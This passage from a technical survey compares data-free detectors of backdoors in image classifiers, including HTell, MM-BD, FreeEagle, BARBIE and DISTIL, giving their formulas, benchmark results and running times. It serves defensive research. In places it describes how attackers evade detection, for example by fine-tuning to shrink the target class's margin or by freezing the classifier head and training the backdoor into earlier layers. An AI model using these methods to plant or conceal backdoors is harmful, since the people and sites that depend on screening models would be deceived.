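Researchers testing a competing method are not neutral, and the method might have done better with a different threshold or more careful tuning. But the original AUC came from only 20 models, too few to show how well the method would work on other networks. When it fails, no logit rises much, so the defender sees no sign that the model is backdoored.

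### How often one image's pattern works on another

When a model has only two classes, a defender needs a statistic they can interpret without other classes or reference models. Xiang et al. use expected transferability (ET). For two random images from the same class, ET is the probability that a small pattern found to change the model's prediction for the first also changes its prediction for the second.

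The defender estimates it as follows:

1. Start from a random point and find a small pattern that changes the class of one image.
2. Apply that pattern to the other images of the same class, and list those whose class changes.
3. Repeat with new random starts until four repeats in a row add nothing to the list.
4. Calculate the fraction of the other images that are on the list.
5. Do the same for every image in the class and average the fractions.

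If the average is above one half, the detector reports the other class as a backdoor target. The repeats are necessary because many small patterns can change the same image, and the first one found may miss the shortcut.

With two images, each fraction is 0 or 1, so the average can only be 0, one half or 1. In the experiments with two images per class, a result of exactly one half counted as an error for both clean and backdoored models, so the reported accuracy is slightly too low.

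### Why the threshold is one half

Call the two images X and Y. Let a be the probability that each image's pattern works on the other, and b the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, with total probability 1 − a − b, only one of the two patterns transfers. The images are drawn in the same way, so X's pattern is the one that transfers in half of these cases. This gives

ET = a + (1 − a − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

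ET is therefore above one half exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than no transfer at all. For example, ET is 0.15 when a = 0.05 and b = 0.75, and 0.90 when a = 0.85 and b = 0.05.

In a clean model, two images usually need different changes, so b should be large. Xiang and colleagues tested six clean models with 50 pairs of images each and found that, for most pairs, the smallest perturbation that changed both images was larger than the one either image needed alone. In a backdoored model, the trigger changes both images, so the searches can find similar patterns for each, and a should be large.

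There is also a mathematical reason why a should be small in a clean model. If the search always returns a pattern within a small margin ε of the smallest possible size, a pattern can transfer in both directions only when the two images need changes of nearly the same size. The probability of this approaches zero as ε does. With a = 0, the formula becomes (1 − b)/2, which cannot exceed one half.

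However, that argument also applies to a backdoored model. A perfect search would find the smallest change for each image, and if that change is smaller than the trigger, the search would never use the backdoor. The paper guarantees an ET of 1 only if the trigger's norm is no larger than ε. The detector needs a search loose enough to return something like the trigger, but not so loose that it returns large patterns that would change the classification of any image. Only experiments can show whether ordinary searches fall in that range.

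### Tests of expected transferability

The main experiments used two-class tasks made from six image datasets, with 20 clean images per class. Xiang and his co-authors ran ET with two searches, one for additive triggers and one for opaque patches. They counted a backdoored model as detected only if ET found every target class.

| | Search for additive triggers | Search for patches |
|---|---|---|
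| Backdoored models caught | 136 of 145 | 103 of 105 |
| Clean models passed | 145 of 145 | 131 of 145 |

The same threshold worked across six datasets and several architectures. Mask size, perturbation norm and the similarity score of Wang and Zhang's team also separated attacked from unattacked classes within most datasets, but the threshold each needed varied by dataset.

A defender who does not know the type of trigger has to run both searches, which would have flagged 14 of the 145 clean models, or about 10%. All the false alarms came from the patch search, possibly because it found natural backdoors. In one example of a missed backdoor, the search returned a pattern that did not transfer because it looked nothing like the trigger.

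To use ET on a model with more classes, the defender treats all the classes except the suspected target as one large class and calculates ET for that class. On CIFAR-100, with one image per class, the highest ET was at least 0.95 in each of three backdoored models and 0.27 in a clean one.

ET judges each target separately, so having several targets in one model does not stop it from detecting them. In a test on five-class models with three images per class, ET detected all ten models with one target and all ten with two, and flagged none of the ten clean models. The original pairwise detector caught all ten models with one target but none with two, because its null distribution is based on the assumption of a single target.

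These multi-class attacks used images from all the non-target classes. With a single source class, ET would probably stay below one half, for the same reason that ordinary pooled estimation fails. The fixed threshold removes the need for something to compare with, but unknown source classes remain a problem.

### Recovering images from the model

ET does not always require real images. On handwritten digits, Xiang and colleagues started from a nearly black picture and adjusted its pixels until the model gave the desired class a probability above 0.9. This is a simple form of model inversion, which uses a model to generate inputs for its own classes. The resulting pictures usually did not look like typical digits.

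ET still worked with generated images, missing one target class across 20 backdoored and 20 clean two-class models. The two groups of classes were even further apart than with real digits. This may be because two generated images have less in common than two real ones, which would make their patterns less likely to transfer without a backdoor. Photographs are harder to recover, and the paper leaves them for later work.

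Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *DeepInspect* (2019), had already built a full detector on model inversion. It first recovers a stand-in dataset by minimising

c(x) = 1 − f(x; t) + A(x)

for each class t, where f(x; t) is the model's probability for that class and A(x) is an optional penalty on unrealistic images. In their timing tests, they recovered five images per class.

DeepInspect then trains a generator, a second neural network that takes random numbers z and a class t and produces a trigger G(z, t). The suspect model stays fixed and judges the results. Three losses guide the training:

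- The trigger loss is low when the model assigns the stand-in image plus G(z, t) to class t.
- An adversarial loss, borrowed from generative adversarial networks, is meant to keep the altered image hard to tell from the original.
- The size loss is max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − c), so it penalises a trigger only when its L1 norm exceeds a limit c.

Chen and her co-authors weight the losses so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time. The detector then looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, using a version of Neural Cleanse's outlier test that measures spread only among the values below the median.

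DeepInspect uses one generator for all classes, so the defender does not need a separate search for each. Setting up the generator takes time, and Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast as DeepInspect on digits and 1.2 times as fast on traffic signs. But DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on an ImageNet model with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times as fast on face-recognition models with 2,622.

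### How DeepInspect did, and what it assumes

DeepInspect flagged all five backdoored models in the main test and none of their clean counterparts. On traffic-sign models, when both methods used recovered images, Neural Cleanse missed triggers of 2 by 2, 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels, while DeepInspect missed none. The two methods did about equally well with real images, so the generator's advantage seems to be that it works better with poor substitutes for them.

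The method still assumes that one small additive change can move images from all other classes to the target. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, lists DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse as relying on the same sign, an abnormally small perturbation. That test has the same weaknesses when it uses recovered images. On a digit model whose trigger sent images to one of several targets at random, DeepInspect succeeded when three or five of the ten classes were targets but failed when seven were.

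A source-specific backdoor would also be a problem. Chen and colleagues say the method handles attacks from all classes to one or several targets. For some other attacks, they suggest checking each pair of classes, which would again make the number of cases quadratic in the number of classes.

DeepInspect is described as a black-box method that needs only the model's confidence scores, but its model inversion and generator training both use gradient descent. A customer who can only send images to a remote service would have to estimate the gradients from many queries, which could be slow for large images.

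### DISTIL: searching with an image generator

Pictures recovered from a classifier may be unrealistic because the classifier encodes only what separates its classes. A generator trained on ordinary photographs captures much more of what pictures look like. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a generator to look for triggers.

Their generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, DISTIL uses the suspect classifier to push the picture in a direction that favours a backdoor. For a source class s and a target class t, the procedure is:

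1. Start from random noise.
2. Calculate how each pixel should change to raise the classifier's probability for t relative to s.
3. Let the diffusion model remove some noise, and add the change from step 2 and a small amount of fresh random noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture is complete, which takes 50 rounds.
5. Keep the picture as a candidate trigger if the classifier assigns it to t with high probability, such as 0.95. Otherwise start again, up to a limit of five attempts.
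6. Add the candidate to held-out images of class s and measure its effect.

Steps 2 and 3 replace the diffusion model's usual prediction μ for the next picture with

μ′ = μ + Σ·∇ log(f(t | x) / f(s | x)) + λη

Σ is the diffusion model's covariance, which scales the classifier's guidance. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the ratio of the two probabilities rises fastest. The last term is fresh noise, where η is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and λ sets the strength of the noise.

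The fresh noise regularises the search. A search over pixels can easily find a fragile pattern that fools any classifier, clean or backdoored. Random noise tends to destroy such patterns, while a real trigger should survive it. The diffusion model also restricts the search to patterns it is likely to produce.

To compute the final score for a pair, DISTIL adds the candidate trigger to the held-out images and subtracts the average probability of s from the average probability of t. The model's score is the highest score over all pairs. DISTIL does not require the trigger to be small, but it assumes that a single pattern, added to many images, will reproduce the trigger's effect.

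### Which parts of DISTIL help

Mirzaei and colleagues tested the method on six rounds of TrojAI models, changing one part at a time. The table gives the percentage of models classified correctly. Round 0 was a trial round before the first contest.

| Version | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DISTIL | 83.1 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| Search over pixels, no diffusion model | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 57.4 |
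| No fresh noise | 81.9 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| Fixed settings, no tuning | 80.6 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 74.1 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| Generator trained on LSUN | 78.6 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 77.0 |
| Clean images also guide the search | 84.5 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 86.0 | 83.9 |

The diffusion model makes the largest difference, up to 24 percentage points. The fresh noise adds only one to four.

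DISTIL's standard generator was trained on about 64 million images. Replacing it with one trained on the LSUN image collection lowered accuracy by three to nine points. Because DISTIL relies on a generator trained on other people's images instead of the defender's own, it may work less well on medical scans or other images unlike the generator's training data.

Tuning accounts for another two to seven points. The standard settings were chosen using TrojAI's training models as reference models. A defender without reference models would get results closer to those in the row with fixed settings.

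Step 6 also uses real images. DISTIL can generate candidate triggers without them, but its published score depends on held-out images of the source class. The paper calls the method data-free, but only the trigger search is. A defender with no images would have to score the candidates on substitutes, and the accuracy figures do not cover that case.

### How large the gains are

In the paper's tests on BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and backdoored models, DISTIL averaged 88.5% accuracy over 11 attacks and three datasets, 7.1 percentage points above the next-best method's average. It had the highest accuracy in 25 of the 33 combinations of attack and dataset. One of its weaker results was 82% to 86% accuracy on WaNet, an attack that bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. On object detectors, the paper reports a gain of up to 9.4 percentage points.

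A detector can correctly flag a model as backdoored but misidentify the target class. On backdoored traffic-sign models, DISTIL identified the right target class only about 72% of the time. These errors matter if the defender wants to use the candidate trigger to repair the model.

The results on TrojAI are closer. K-Arm beat DISTIL by four to eight points in rounds 0, 1 and 3, and DISTIL's slightly higher average comes from round 11, where it scored 80.4% and K-Arm 61.7%. The comparison may also understate K-Arm's accuracy, because its scores in rounds 2 to 4 are about what Shen et al. reported without the symmetry test, which raised accuracy to around 90%.

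For object detectors, DISTIL also pushes the predicted boxes towards a corner of the picture. It classified 63.7% of the models correctly, compared with 54.3% for the best alternative tested. The comparison did not include ODSCAN, the specialised scanner that averaged 94% on another set of object detectors.

### The search over class pairs remains

DISTIL has to generate a candidate for every ordered pair of classes. A traffic-sign model with 43 classes therefore requires 90,300 diffusion steps even if every first attempt succeeds. Each step runs both the diffusion model and the classifier. On an RTX A5000 GPU, the average time per model rose from about four minutes in rounds 0 and 1 to 2.1 hours in round 4 and 14.4 hours in round 11.

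A faster version tests only one source class for each target, so it runs one search per class. It picks the source class whose average internal features are least similar to the target's, on the theory that only a strong shortcut could connect two such different classes. Calculating those averages would normally require example images of every class.

This cut the time in round 11 to 0.2 hours. By the paper's own figures, the faster version lost two to six points of accuracy in every round, although the paper says it does not sacrifice accuracy. The loss was smallest, at 2.3 points, in round 4, where each trigger had a single source class. One would expect the loss to be largest for such triggers, because the chosen class will often not be the attacker's source class. Spill-over to other classes may have made them easier to find.

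## Detecting a backdoor from weights and internal responses

A defender can check whether a model has a backdoor without seeing the trigger. Training a network to respond to a trigger also changes how it responds to inputs without one, and several detectors look for that change. They need no clean images and no formula for the trigger.

These methods differ in how far back through the network they must calculate gradients. MM-BD calculates them through the whole network, while FreeEagle and BARBIE calculate them through the later layers. HTell and the final-layer weight tests calculate no gradients.

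### MM-BD: the largest margin for each class

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, measure how strongly any image at all can make the model favour each class. If g_c(x) is the logit of class c for an image x, the margin of c is its lead over the next-best class:

g_c(x) − max g_k(x), over all k ≠ c

The maximum margin r_c is the largest value of this lead over all possible images, including ones that look like nothing in particular.

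A backdoor should inflate the maximum margin of its target class because the trigger, such as a yellow square, is the same in every poisoned image, while real features, such as those of birds, vary with species and pose. The network overfits to the repeated trigger, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others.

A linear model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose g_c(x) = w_c·x, and the model classifies every training image, clean or poisoned, with a margin of at least τ. For a clean image x of source class s, and the same image with an additive trigger v and the label t,

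(w_s − w_t)·x ≥ τ
(w_t − w_s)·(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines gives

(w_t − w_s)·v ≥ 2τ

The trigger alone therefore puts the target at least 2τ ahead of the source class, twice the lead guaranteed for a real image. This makes an outlier plausible but doesn't prove there will be one, because an ordinary class may have a margin far above its guaranteed minimum. If there is only one source class, the argument also doesn't bound the target's lead over the other classes.

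The detector works as follows:

1. For each class, start from an image of random pixels.
2. Change the pixels by gradient ascent to increase the margin, keeping them in the valid range, until the margin stops growing.
3. Repeat from 30 random starts and keep the largest margin.
4. Set aside the largest of the K class margins, r_max, and fit a Gamma distribution H to the rest.
5. Raise an alarm if p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1) is below 0.05.

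The search covers all images, so detection doesn't depend on how the trigger changes a picture or how many source classes the attack has. Detection is less reliable when the network has learned the backdoor poorly. In tests with a clean-label attack, the method caught one of ten models when the attack success rate was 11%, six at 65% and all ten at 94%.

As with L-RED, a ten-class model leaves only nine values for the null distribution, and the method treats them as a complete sample. The method flagged 11% to 13% of clean CIFAR-10 models at a threshold that should flag 5%. An all-to-all backdoor leaves no unattacked class for comparison, but the statistic still separated attacked from unattacked classes almost perfectly when the threshold was based on clean models.

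### Large margins without a backdoor

A clean model can also have one unusually large margin. Wang and colleagues trained clean CIFAR-10 classifiers with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and more in the tenth, "truck". The detector worked when the imbalance was moderate but raised false alarms when it was severe. Developers commonly correct for imbalance by reweighting the training data so that each class appears equally often during training, but the defender may not know whether the developer did this.

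Poisoning adds images to the target class, so the same team tested whether the method detects only this imbalance. On a poisoned training set with exactly 4,000 images per class, the p-value was still 0.00000027.

An attacker who controls training can also suppress the signal. Fine-tuning a backdoored model to shrink the target class's maximum margin and enlarge those of the other classes raised the p-value to 0.34, while the attack success rate stayed at 96%. One pass over the data took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for the whole of normal training, but the extra time is unlikely to stop an attacker.

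### FreeEagle: probabilities that leak to the target class

*FreeEagle* (2023) avoids searching over images by starting in the middle of the network. It treats the early layers as a feature extractor and the later ones as a classifier. For a backdoor to work, the classifier must give the trigger's features priority over those of the source class. The paper suggests that, as a result, even when an input from a source class has no trigger, the classifier gives the target class a slightly higher probability than other wrong classes, perhaps 0.01 instead of 0.00001.

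Real images vary too much to show this reliably, so the method creates an idealised internal representation of each class:

1. Split the network near the middle, or around the tenth layer if it has more than 30.
2. For each class c, start from a random vector h at the split and adjust it to minimise L(C(h), c) + 0.005·‖h‖, where C is the later part of the network and L is the usual training loss. If the split follows a layer that outputs only non-negative values, keep h non-negative too.
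3. Do this twice per class and average the two vectors.
4. Feed each class's vector through the later layers and record the probabilities of all the other classes.
5. For each class, average the probabilities it receives from the other classes' vectors.
6. Calculate (largest average − Q₃)/(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the averages.

This requires only two optimisations per class but gives a value for every ordered pair of classes. A backdoor with one source class raises only one of these values, but that can be enough to detect it. In a 43-class model, if one probability for the target is 0.01 and the other 41 are 0.00001, the target's average is about 25 times what it would be if all 42 were 0.00001.

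Similar classes complicate the last step because they can stand out even in a clean model. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, for example, the "dog" vector gives "cat" a fairly high probability. A weak backdoor adds a second class with a high probability, which raises the upper quartile and can make the score lower than in a clean model. The method therefore measures how far the score is from a typical clean value (1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale) and treats large deviations in either direction as suspicious. It works less well with few classes because quartiles of a few values are not very informative.

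An attacker can try to hide the backdoor in the early layers and train the later ones only on clean data. When the division between them was at the layer FreeEagle inspects, detection fell to 44% on traffic-sign models. But the attack success rate also fell, to about 5%, because so few layers were left to carry the backdoor.

### BARBIE: which representation wins in a mixture

Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE* (2025), also split the network near the middle, but they make the internal representations of two classes compete. Let v_b and v_k be representations of classes b and k. The relative competition score is the smallest β for which the later layers assign the mixture

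(1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k

to class k. A high score means that it takes a lot of k to overcome b.

The score is closely related to the margin. If the later layers were linear and no third class interfered, the prediction would change at

β = m_b/(m_b + m_k)

where m_b is the lead of b over k at v_b, and m_k is the lead of k over b at v_k. With leads of 6 and 4, the score is 0.6. A target class with an inflated lead therefore scores high. In an experiment that used real images, the target of a universal backdoor had an average score of 0.65, compared with 0.44 and 0.52 for two classes in a clean model.

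Scores are lower for other types of backdoor. With a source-specific backdoor, the source class was easily overridden and averaged 0.32. When each image had its own trigger, the target class averaged only 0.17, because a representation tied to one image has little influence on others.

Without images, the method has to recover the representations by optimisation. An "ordinary" representation of class k minimises the training loss for k. For the target of a backdoor, this produces a mixture of real features and trigger features. An "isolated" representation also pushes the other classes down, by minimising

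L(C(v), k) − α/(K − 1) · Σ L(C(v), j), over all j ≠ k

This is meant to bring out the trigger features. The method then mixes the isolated representation of b with the ordinary representation of k, for all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. When both representations were ordinary, the average detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 97% to 41%.

The detector summarises the table of scores with many indicators, including each class's average in both directions and the spread and skewness of the whole table. It compares these indicators with ranges measured on known clean models, widened to allow for normal variation. Without the widening, it flagged 16% to 22% of clean models, depending on the dataset. The result applies to the whole model and doesn't identify the target class.

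### What a backdoor requires of the final layer

The remaining detectors examine only the head, where the arithmetic is simple enough to follow. In a linear head, the logit of class i is

z_i = w_i·h + b_i

where h is the feature vector from the rest of the network, w_i is the weight vector of class i and b_i is its bias. Suppose a clean image of source class s has features h, and adding the trigger changes them to h + δ. The attack succeeds with a margin of Δ if

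(w_t − w_j)·h + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ, for every class j other than t

For j = s, the first and last terms together are negative, because the clean image belongs to s. If s leads t by m on that image, the condition becomes

(w_t − w_s)·δ ≥ Δ + m

Training can satisfy this by making the target's weight vector longer, turning it towards δ, or making δ larger. It can also raise the target's bias, which reduces m. Early in training, each poisoned image adds a multiple of its own features to w_t and a positive amount to b_t, so the gradient pushes towards several of these changes at once.

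Changes to w_t and b_t apply to every input, with or without a trigger. They tend to enlarge the target's decision region, the set of feature vectors that the head assigns to that class. But the inequality doesn't guarantee a larger region, because a large enough δ can satisfy it with an unchanged head.

### Reading the weights

The simplest test looks for a class with unusually large weights. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* describes an earlier method, DQ, by Fields and colleagues, which averages each class's final-layer weights and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. DQ doesn't run the model and takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

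DQ relies on the network satisfying the inequality in one particular way. In one backdoored ResNet-18, the target class's weights looked ordinary but its bias was the largest. In a GoogLeNet model, the target's median weight was normal and only the upper quartile stood out. In some PreActResNet-18 models, a long tail of low weights pulled the target's average down, and DQ missed all 72 patch backdoors in tests on that architecture.

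### HTell: random vectors into the head

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (May 2026) introduces HTell, a detector that tests the model's decision regions instead of its weights. HTell feeds random vectors, or probes, into the head and records which class the head predicts for each. If a backdoor has enlarged the target class's region, more probes should land in it, whichever parameter caused the growth.

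1. Send 32 images of random noise through the earlier layers to find the range of the features that reach the head.
2. If the features are never negative, draw each number in a probe uniformly between 0 and 1. If they can have either sign, draw it from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ of at least a third of the largest absolute value observed.
3. Feed N probes into the head in one batch and convert the logits into probabilities. Let p_ni be the probability of class i for probe n.
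4. For each class, calculate either the mean confidence, (1/N)·Σ p_ni, or the probability norm, √(Σ p_ni²), summing over the probes.
5. Raise an alarm if the largest value exceeds a threshold, and report that class as the target.

The architecture determines the range of the features, which usually determines the type of probe. ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet pass non-negative features to the head, so they get uniform probes. EfficientNet and PreActResNet-18 have signed features, so they get Gaussian probes. SqueezeNet's features are also non-negative, but its head averages over many positions, which would smooth out uniform noise, so it gets Gaussian probes with a larger spread.

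The two kinds of probe respond to different changes in the head. With uniform probes and a linear head, the average logit of class i is

½·Σ w_ij + b_i

where the sum runs over the features j. This is half the class's total weight plus its bias, so the test covers what DQ measures and also the bias. With Gaussian probes, the positive and negative contributions cancel and the average logit is just b_i, but the logits have a standard deviation of σ·‖w_i‖. A long weight vector then produces very high logits on some probes and very low ones on others, even if its average weight is unremarkable.

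HTell can miss many backdoored models if its probes don't suit the architecture. With uniform probes, it caught 99% of backdoored ResNet-18 models but only 57% of PreActResNet-18 models. With Gaussian probes, it caught 81% and 98%, respectively.

Mean confidence is the usual statistic, but the probability norm is used for PreActResNet-18. The norm gives extra weight to a few very confident responses. A class that gets a probability of 0.2 on each of 100 probes has a mean of 0.2 and a norm of 2. A class that gets 1 on 20 probes and 0 on the other 80 has the same mean but a norm of about 4.5. The norm also grows with the number of probes, so a threshold is valid only for the number used to set it.

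### A worked example with three classes

This example uses a head with three features, three classes and no biases. The weight vectors are (2, 0, 0) for class A, (0, 2, 0) for B and (0, 0, 2) for C. The four probes are (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), (0.3, 0.8, 0.6), (0.5, 0.4, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.3). A real test would use many more. Each feature averages 0.5 across the four probes.

The first probe gives logits of 1.8, 0.4 and 0.8, which correspond to probabilities of 0.62, 0.15 and 0.23. The average probabilities over all four probes are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32 for the three classes.

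Suppose an attacker chooses C as the target, and the trigger adds an amount d to the third feature. A clean image of class A with features (1, 0, 0) has logits of 2, 0 and 0. With the original head, the trigger succeeds only if 2d is greater than 2, so d must exceed 1. If training doubles C's weight vector to (0, 0, 4), d only has to exceed 0.5. The doubling also raises C's mean confidence on the probes from 0.32 to 0.54. With a threshold of 0.45, HTell would flag the model and correctly identify C as the target.

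But a clean head can give nearly the same result. With the original weights and a bias of 1 for C, the first probe's logits become 1.8, 0.4 and 1.8, and C's mean confidence over the four probes is 0.55. A classifier could learn this bias from clean training data with about 2.7 times as many images of C as of each other class, because the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.

The table shows the other statistics for the three heads. Each entry lists A, B and C. For the maximum margin, each feature can take any value from 0 to 1.

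| Head | Mean confidence | Maximum margin | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.34, 0.34, 0.32 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| C's weights doubled | 0.23, 0.22, 0.54 | 2, 2, 4 | 0.67, 0.67, 1.33 |
| C's bias raised to 1 | 0.23, 0.22, 0.55 | 1, 1, 3 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |

In the clean but unbalanced head, class C stands out on both mean confidence and maximum margin. It doesn't stand out on average weight, but that measure would also miss a backdoor that works through the bias. No threshold on mean confidence can separate the last two heads, so HTell depends on clean heads being more balanced than the unbalanced one here, or on calibration models with the same imbalance.

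An all-to-all backdoor causes the opposite problem, because doubling all three weight vectors leaves each class with a mean confidence close to a third and no class stands out. For these backdoors and for clean-label attacks, HTell has a variant that compares the whole list of class values with the average list from clean models. This variant can detect that something is wrong with a model but can't identify a target.

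### When the attacker leaves the head alone

The inequality also shows how to evade HTell. An attacker can train a clean model, freeze its head and then train the backdoor into the earlier layers, so that the backdoor relies entirely on δ. This lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and HTell detected only 11% of these models on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs.

Feeding the probes in one block earlier raised detection to 92% and 89%, although the paper gives no false positive rate for this change. An attacker who expected the change could freeze that block as well, but judging by FreeEagle's experiments, the backdoor would become harder to train as more layers are frozen.

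### HTell and its companion

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* appeared in the same month and has the same lead author. Its detector, DFBScanner, starts from the same inequality but extends the weight test, on the view that no single property of the weights will reveal every backdoor.

The method measures twelve properties of each class in the final layer, such as the mean, spread and length of the weight vector, the bias, and how far the vector's direction is from those of other classes. Four formulas then express how unusual each value is among the classes. Together with the original values, these make 60 indicators, and two combinations of weight and bias bring the total to 62. The method selects a useful subset for each architecture and dataset and averages it into one score per class. It flags a model if the list of scores has a low cosine similarity to the average list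 from clean models, and reports the class with the highest score.

| | HTell | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | A head that accepts vectors and returns class scores | The final layer's weights and biases |
| What it examines | The whole head, even if it has several layers | The last layer only |
| Main test | One value per class against a threshold | A list of scores against a clean profile |
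| All-to-all backdoors | Needs the variant | Covered by the main test |
| Time on a desktop processor | 14 ms | 1 ms |
| Time on a Raspberry Pi 5 | 83 ms | 5 ms |
| Detection with a frozen head (CIFAR-10, traffic signs) | 11%, 5% | 12%, 3% |

The second row matters most for networks with several fully connected layers at the end. DFBScanner caught only 80% of backdoors in VGG-16 and 66% in a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, and the paper's explanation is that the anomaly spreads over those layers. HTell's probes pass through all of them. However, DFBScanner doesn't need to run the model, and its many indicators can detect changes that barely alter the average response to random vectors.

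### Where the time goes

The table orders the methods by how much of the network they differentiate through. The times are averages per model from the two May 2026 papers. The first four methods and HTell ran on an RTX 3090 GPU, and the last two on an ordinary processor.

| Method | Differentiates through | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Traffic signs, 43 classes | TinyImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
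| Neural Cleanse | Whole network | 377 s | 4,230 s | over 24 hours |
| MM-BD | Whole network | 16 s | 65 s | 1,810 s |
| BARBIE | Later layers | 177 s | 3,626 s | 19,235 s |
| FreeEagle | Later layers | 66 s | 274 s | 1,778 s |
| HTell | Nothing, but runs the head | 8 ms | 13 ms | 15 ms |
| DFBScanner | Nothing | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| DQ | Nothing | 0.2 ms | 0.2 ms | 0.4 ms |

HTell takes milliseconds, while methods that use an optimiser take seconds, because HTell doesn't need gradients. An optimiser runs forward and backward passes through the part of the network it uses at every step, usually for one class at a time. HTell gets the results for all classes together from one forward pass through a small head.

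The running time of gradient-based methods depends as much on the number and length of their searches as on how much of the network they work through. MM-BD works through the whole network but is faster than BARBIE on all three datasets. BARBIE probably spends most of its time recovering the two sets of representations it compares, since Zhang and colleagues needed only 1.5 seconds to compute the competition scores for a CIFAR-10 model.

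MM-BD takes longer on larger networks. On CIFAR-10, its time rose from 29 seconds for ResNet-18 to 39 seconds for ResNet-34 and 51 seconds for ResNet-50, and it took at least an hour and a half on a large vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet. HTell took 2.2 milliseconds for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, whose heads take 512 features, and 8.2 milliseconds for ResNet-50, whose head takes 2,048.

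A few minutes may not matter to someone checking a single download, but a site checking a million image classifiers on one GPU would need about 13 years with MM-BD. With HTell, it would need about three and a half hours, plus the time to load the models.

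## What data-free detectors still need, and how they do in comparative tests

HTell inspects a model without images, but it first had to be tuned on other models. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored reference models to choose the probes, the statistic and the alarm threshold for each architecture. It set the thresholds to catch as many backdoored models as possible while flagging fewer than 5% of clean ones.

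Training reference models takes images and time. If each took 35 minutes, as ordinary CIFAR-10 training did in the MM-BD experiments, training the whole collection on one machine would take about two weeks. This is more practical for a site that can reuse the collection to check a million models than for someone checking a single download.

### Who can build a reference collection

*FreeEagle* motivates data-free detection with the example of a site that hosts a rare-disease classifier and cannot gather suitable medical images. Such a site could not train reference models for that task either, so it would have to use a threshold from models trained on other images.

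A detection threshold chosen for one task may not suit another. In one HTell experiment, the researchers trained classifiers for two tasks on top of the same type of image encoder. The best threshold on mean confidence was 0.179 for house numbers, which have ten classes, and 0.081 for traffic signs, which have 43. Adjusting for the number of classes does not remove the difference. The average confidence per class is 0.1 in the first task and 0.023 in the second, so the thresholds are 1.8 and 3.5 times the average.

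Some data-free methods do not need a reference collection. MM-BD estimates its null distribution from the suspect model itself, and FreeEagle compares its score with a fixed value. BARBIE needs a reference collection because it takes its normal ranges from models known to be clean, although Zhang and colleagues write that their defender has access only to the model under examination.

### When the reference models are a poor match

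A reference collection is useful only if it resembles the suspect model, including in architecture. HTell wrongly flagged at most about 1% of clean models when its probes suited the architecture, but between 8% and 13% when they did not. Its detection rate also fell with unsuitable probes, from 97% to 63% on EfficientNet and from 99% to 75% on VGG-16.

A detector's results can vary with network size, even within the same family. The HTell researchers tested several detectors on ResNets of three sizes, with 48 backdoored and 20 clean models of each size. BARBIE caught 44 of the backdoored ResNet-18 models, 22 of the ResNet-34 models and 13 of the ResNet-50 models. The researchers used the same number of optimisation steps for BARBIE at every size, and they suggest that larger networks may need more. MM-BD wrongly flagged three clean ResNet-18 models, three clean ResNet-34 models and 19 clean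 ResNet-50 models.

Detection also depends on how the attacker trained the model. HTell caught all 48 of these ResNets when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images, the usual rate in its benchmark, but only 43 when the attacker had poisoned 1%. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues) found that detectors that search for triggers or learn from reference models had much more trouble finding backdoors when the attacker trained more aggressively or more conservatively than usual. A defender who trains every reference model with one standard recipe would not notice this weakness.

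New attacks are not always harder to detect. DFBA, which plants a backdoor in about 11 milliseconds by editing a finished model's weights, was no harder for HTell to detect than ordinary poisoning. With the settings from its main benchmark, HTell caught all 64 DFBA models and flagged none of 64 clean ones.

For clean-label and all-to-all attacks, however, the researchers had to use HTell's variant, which required training more reference models. The variant caught 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors and flagged eight of 210 clean models, or about 4%. In the clean-label test, it flagged three of 30 clean models. A defender who does not know the type of attack has to run both the main test and the variant. If the two tests flag different clean models, the combined false positive rate is perhaps 6%, compared with 2% for the main test alone.

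### Comparing two models from different providers

A defender can also compare the suspect model with a second model trained for the same task. In *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the user orders the same model from two independent providers and gives both the same clean dataset, architecture and training settings. Either provider may secretly poison the data, but the method assumes that neither knows how the user will test the models.

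The user then searches for a mask and pattern that change a model's output and also make the two models' internal responses as different as possible. To compare the responses, the method feeds the same n images to both models. For each model, it puts the activations of one layer into a matrix A with one row per image, and calculates

K = H·A·Aᵀ·H

where H subtracts the averages. K is an n-by-n table of how similar the model's responses to each pair of images are. The similarity of the two models is

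CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

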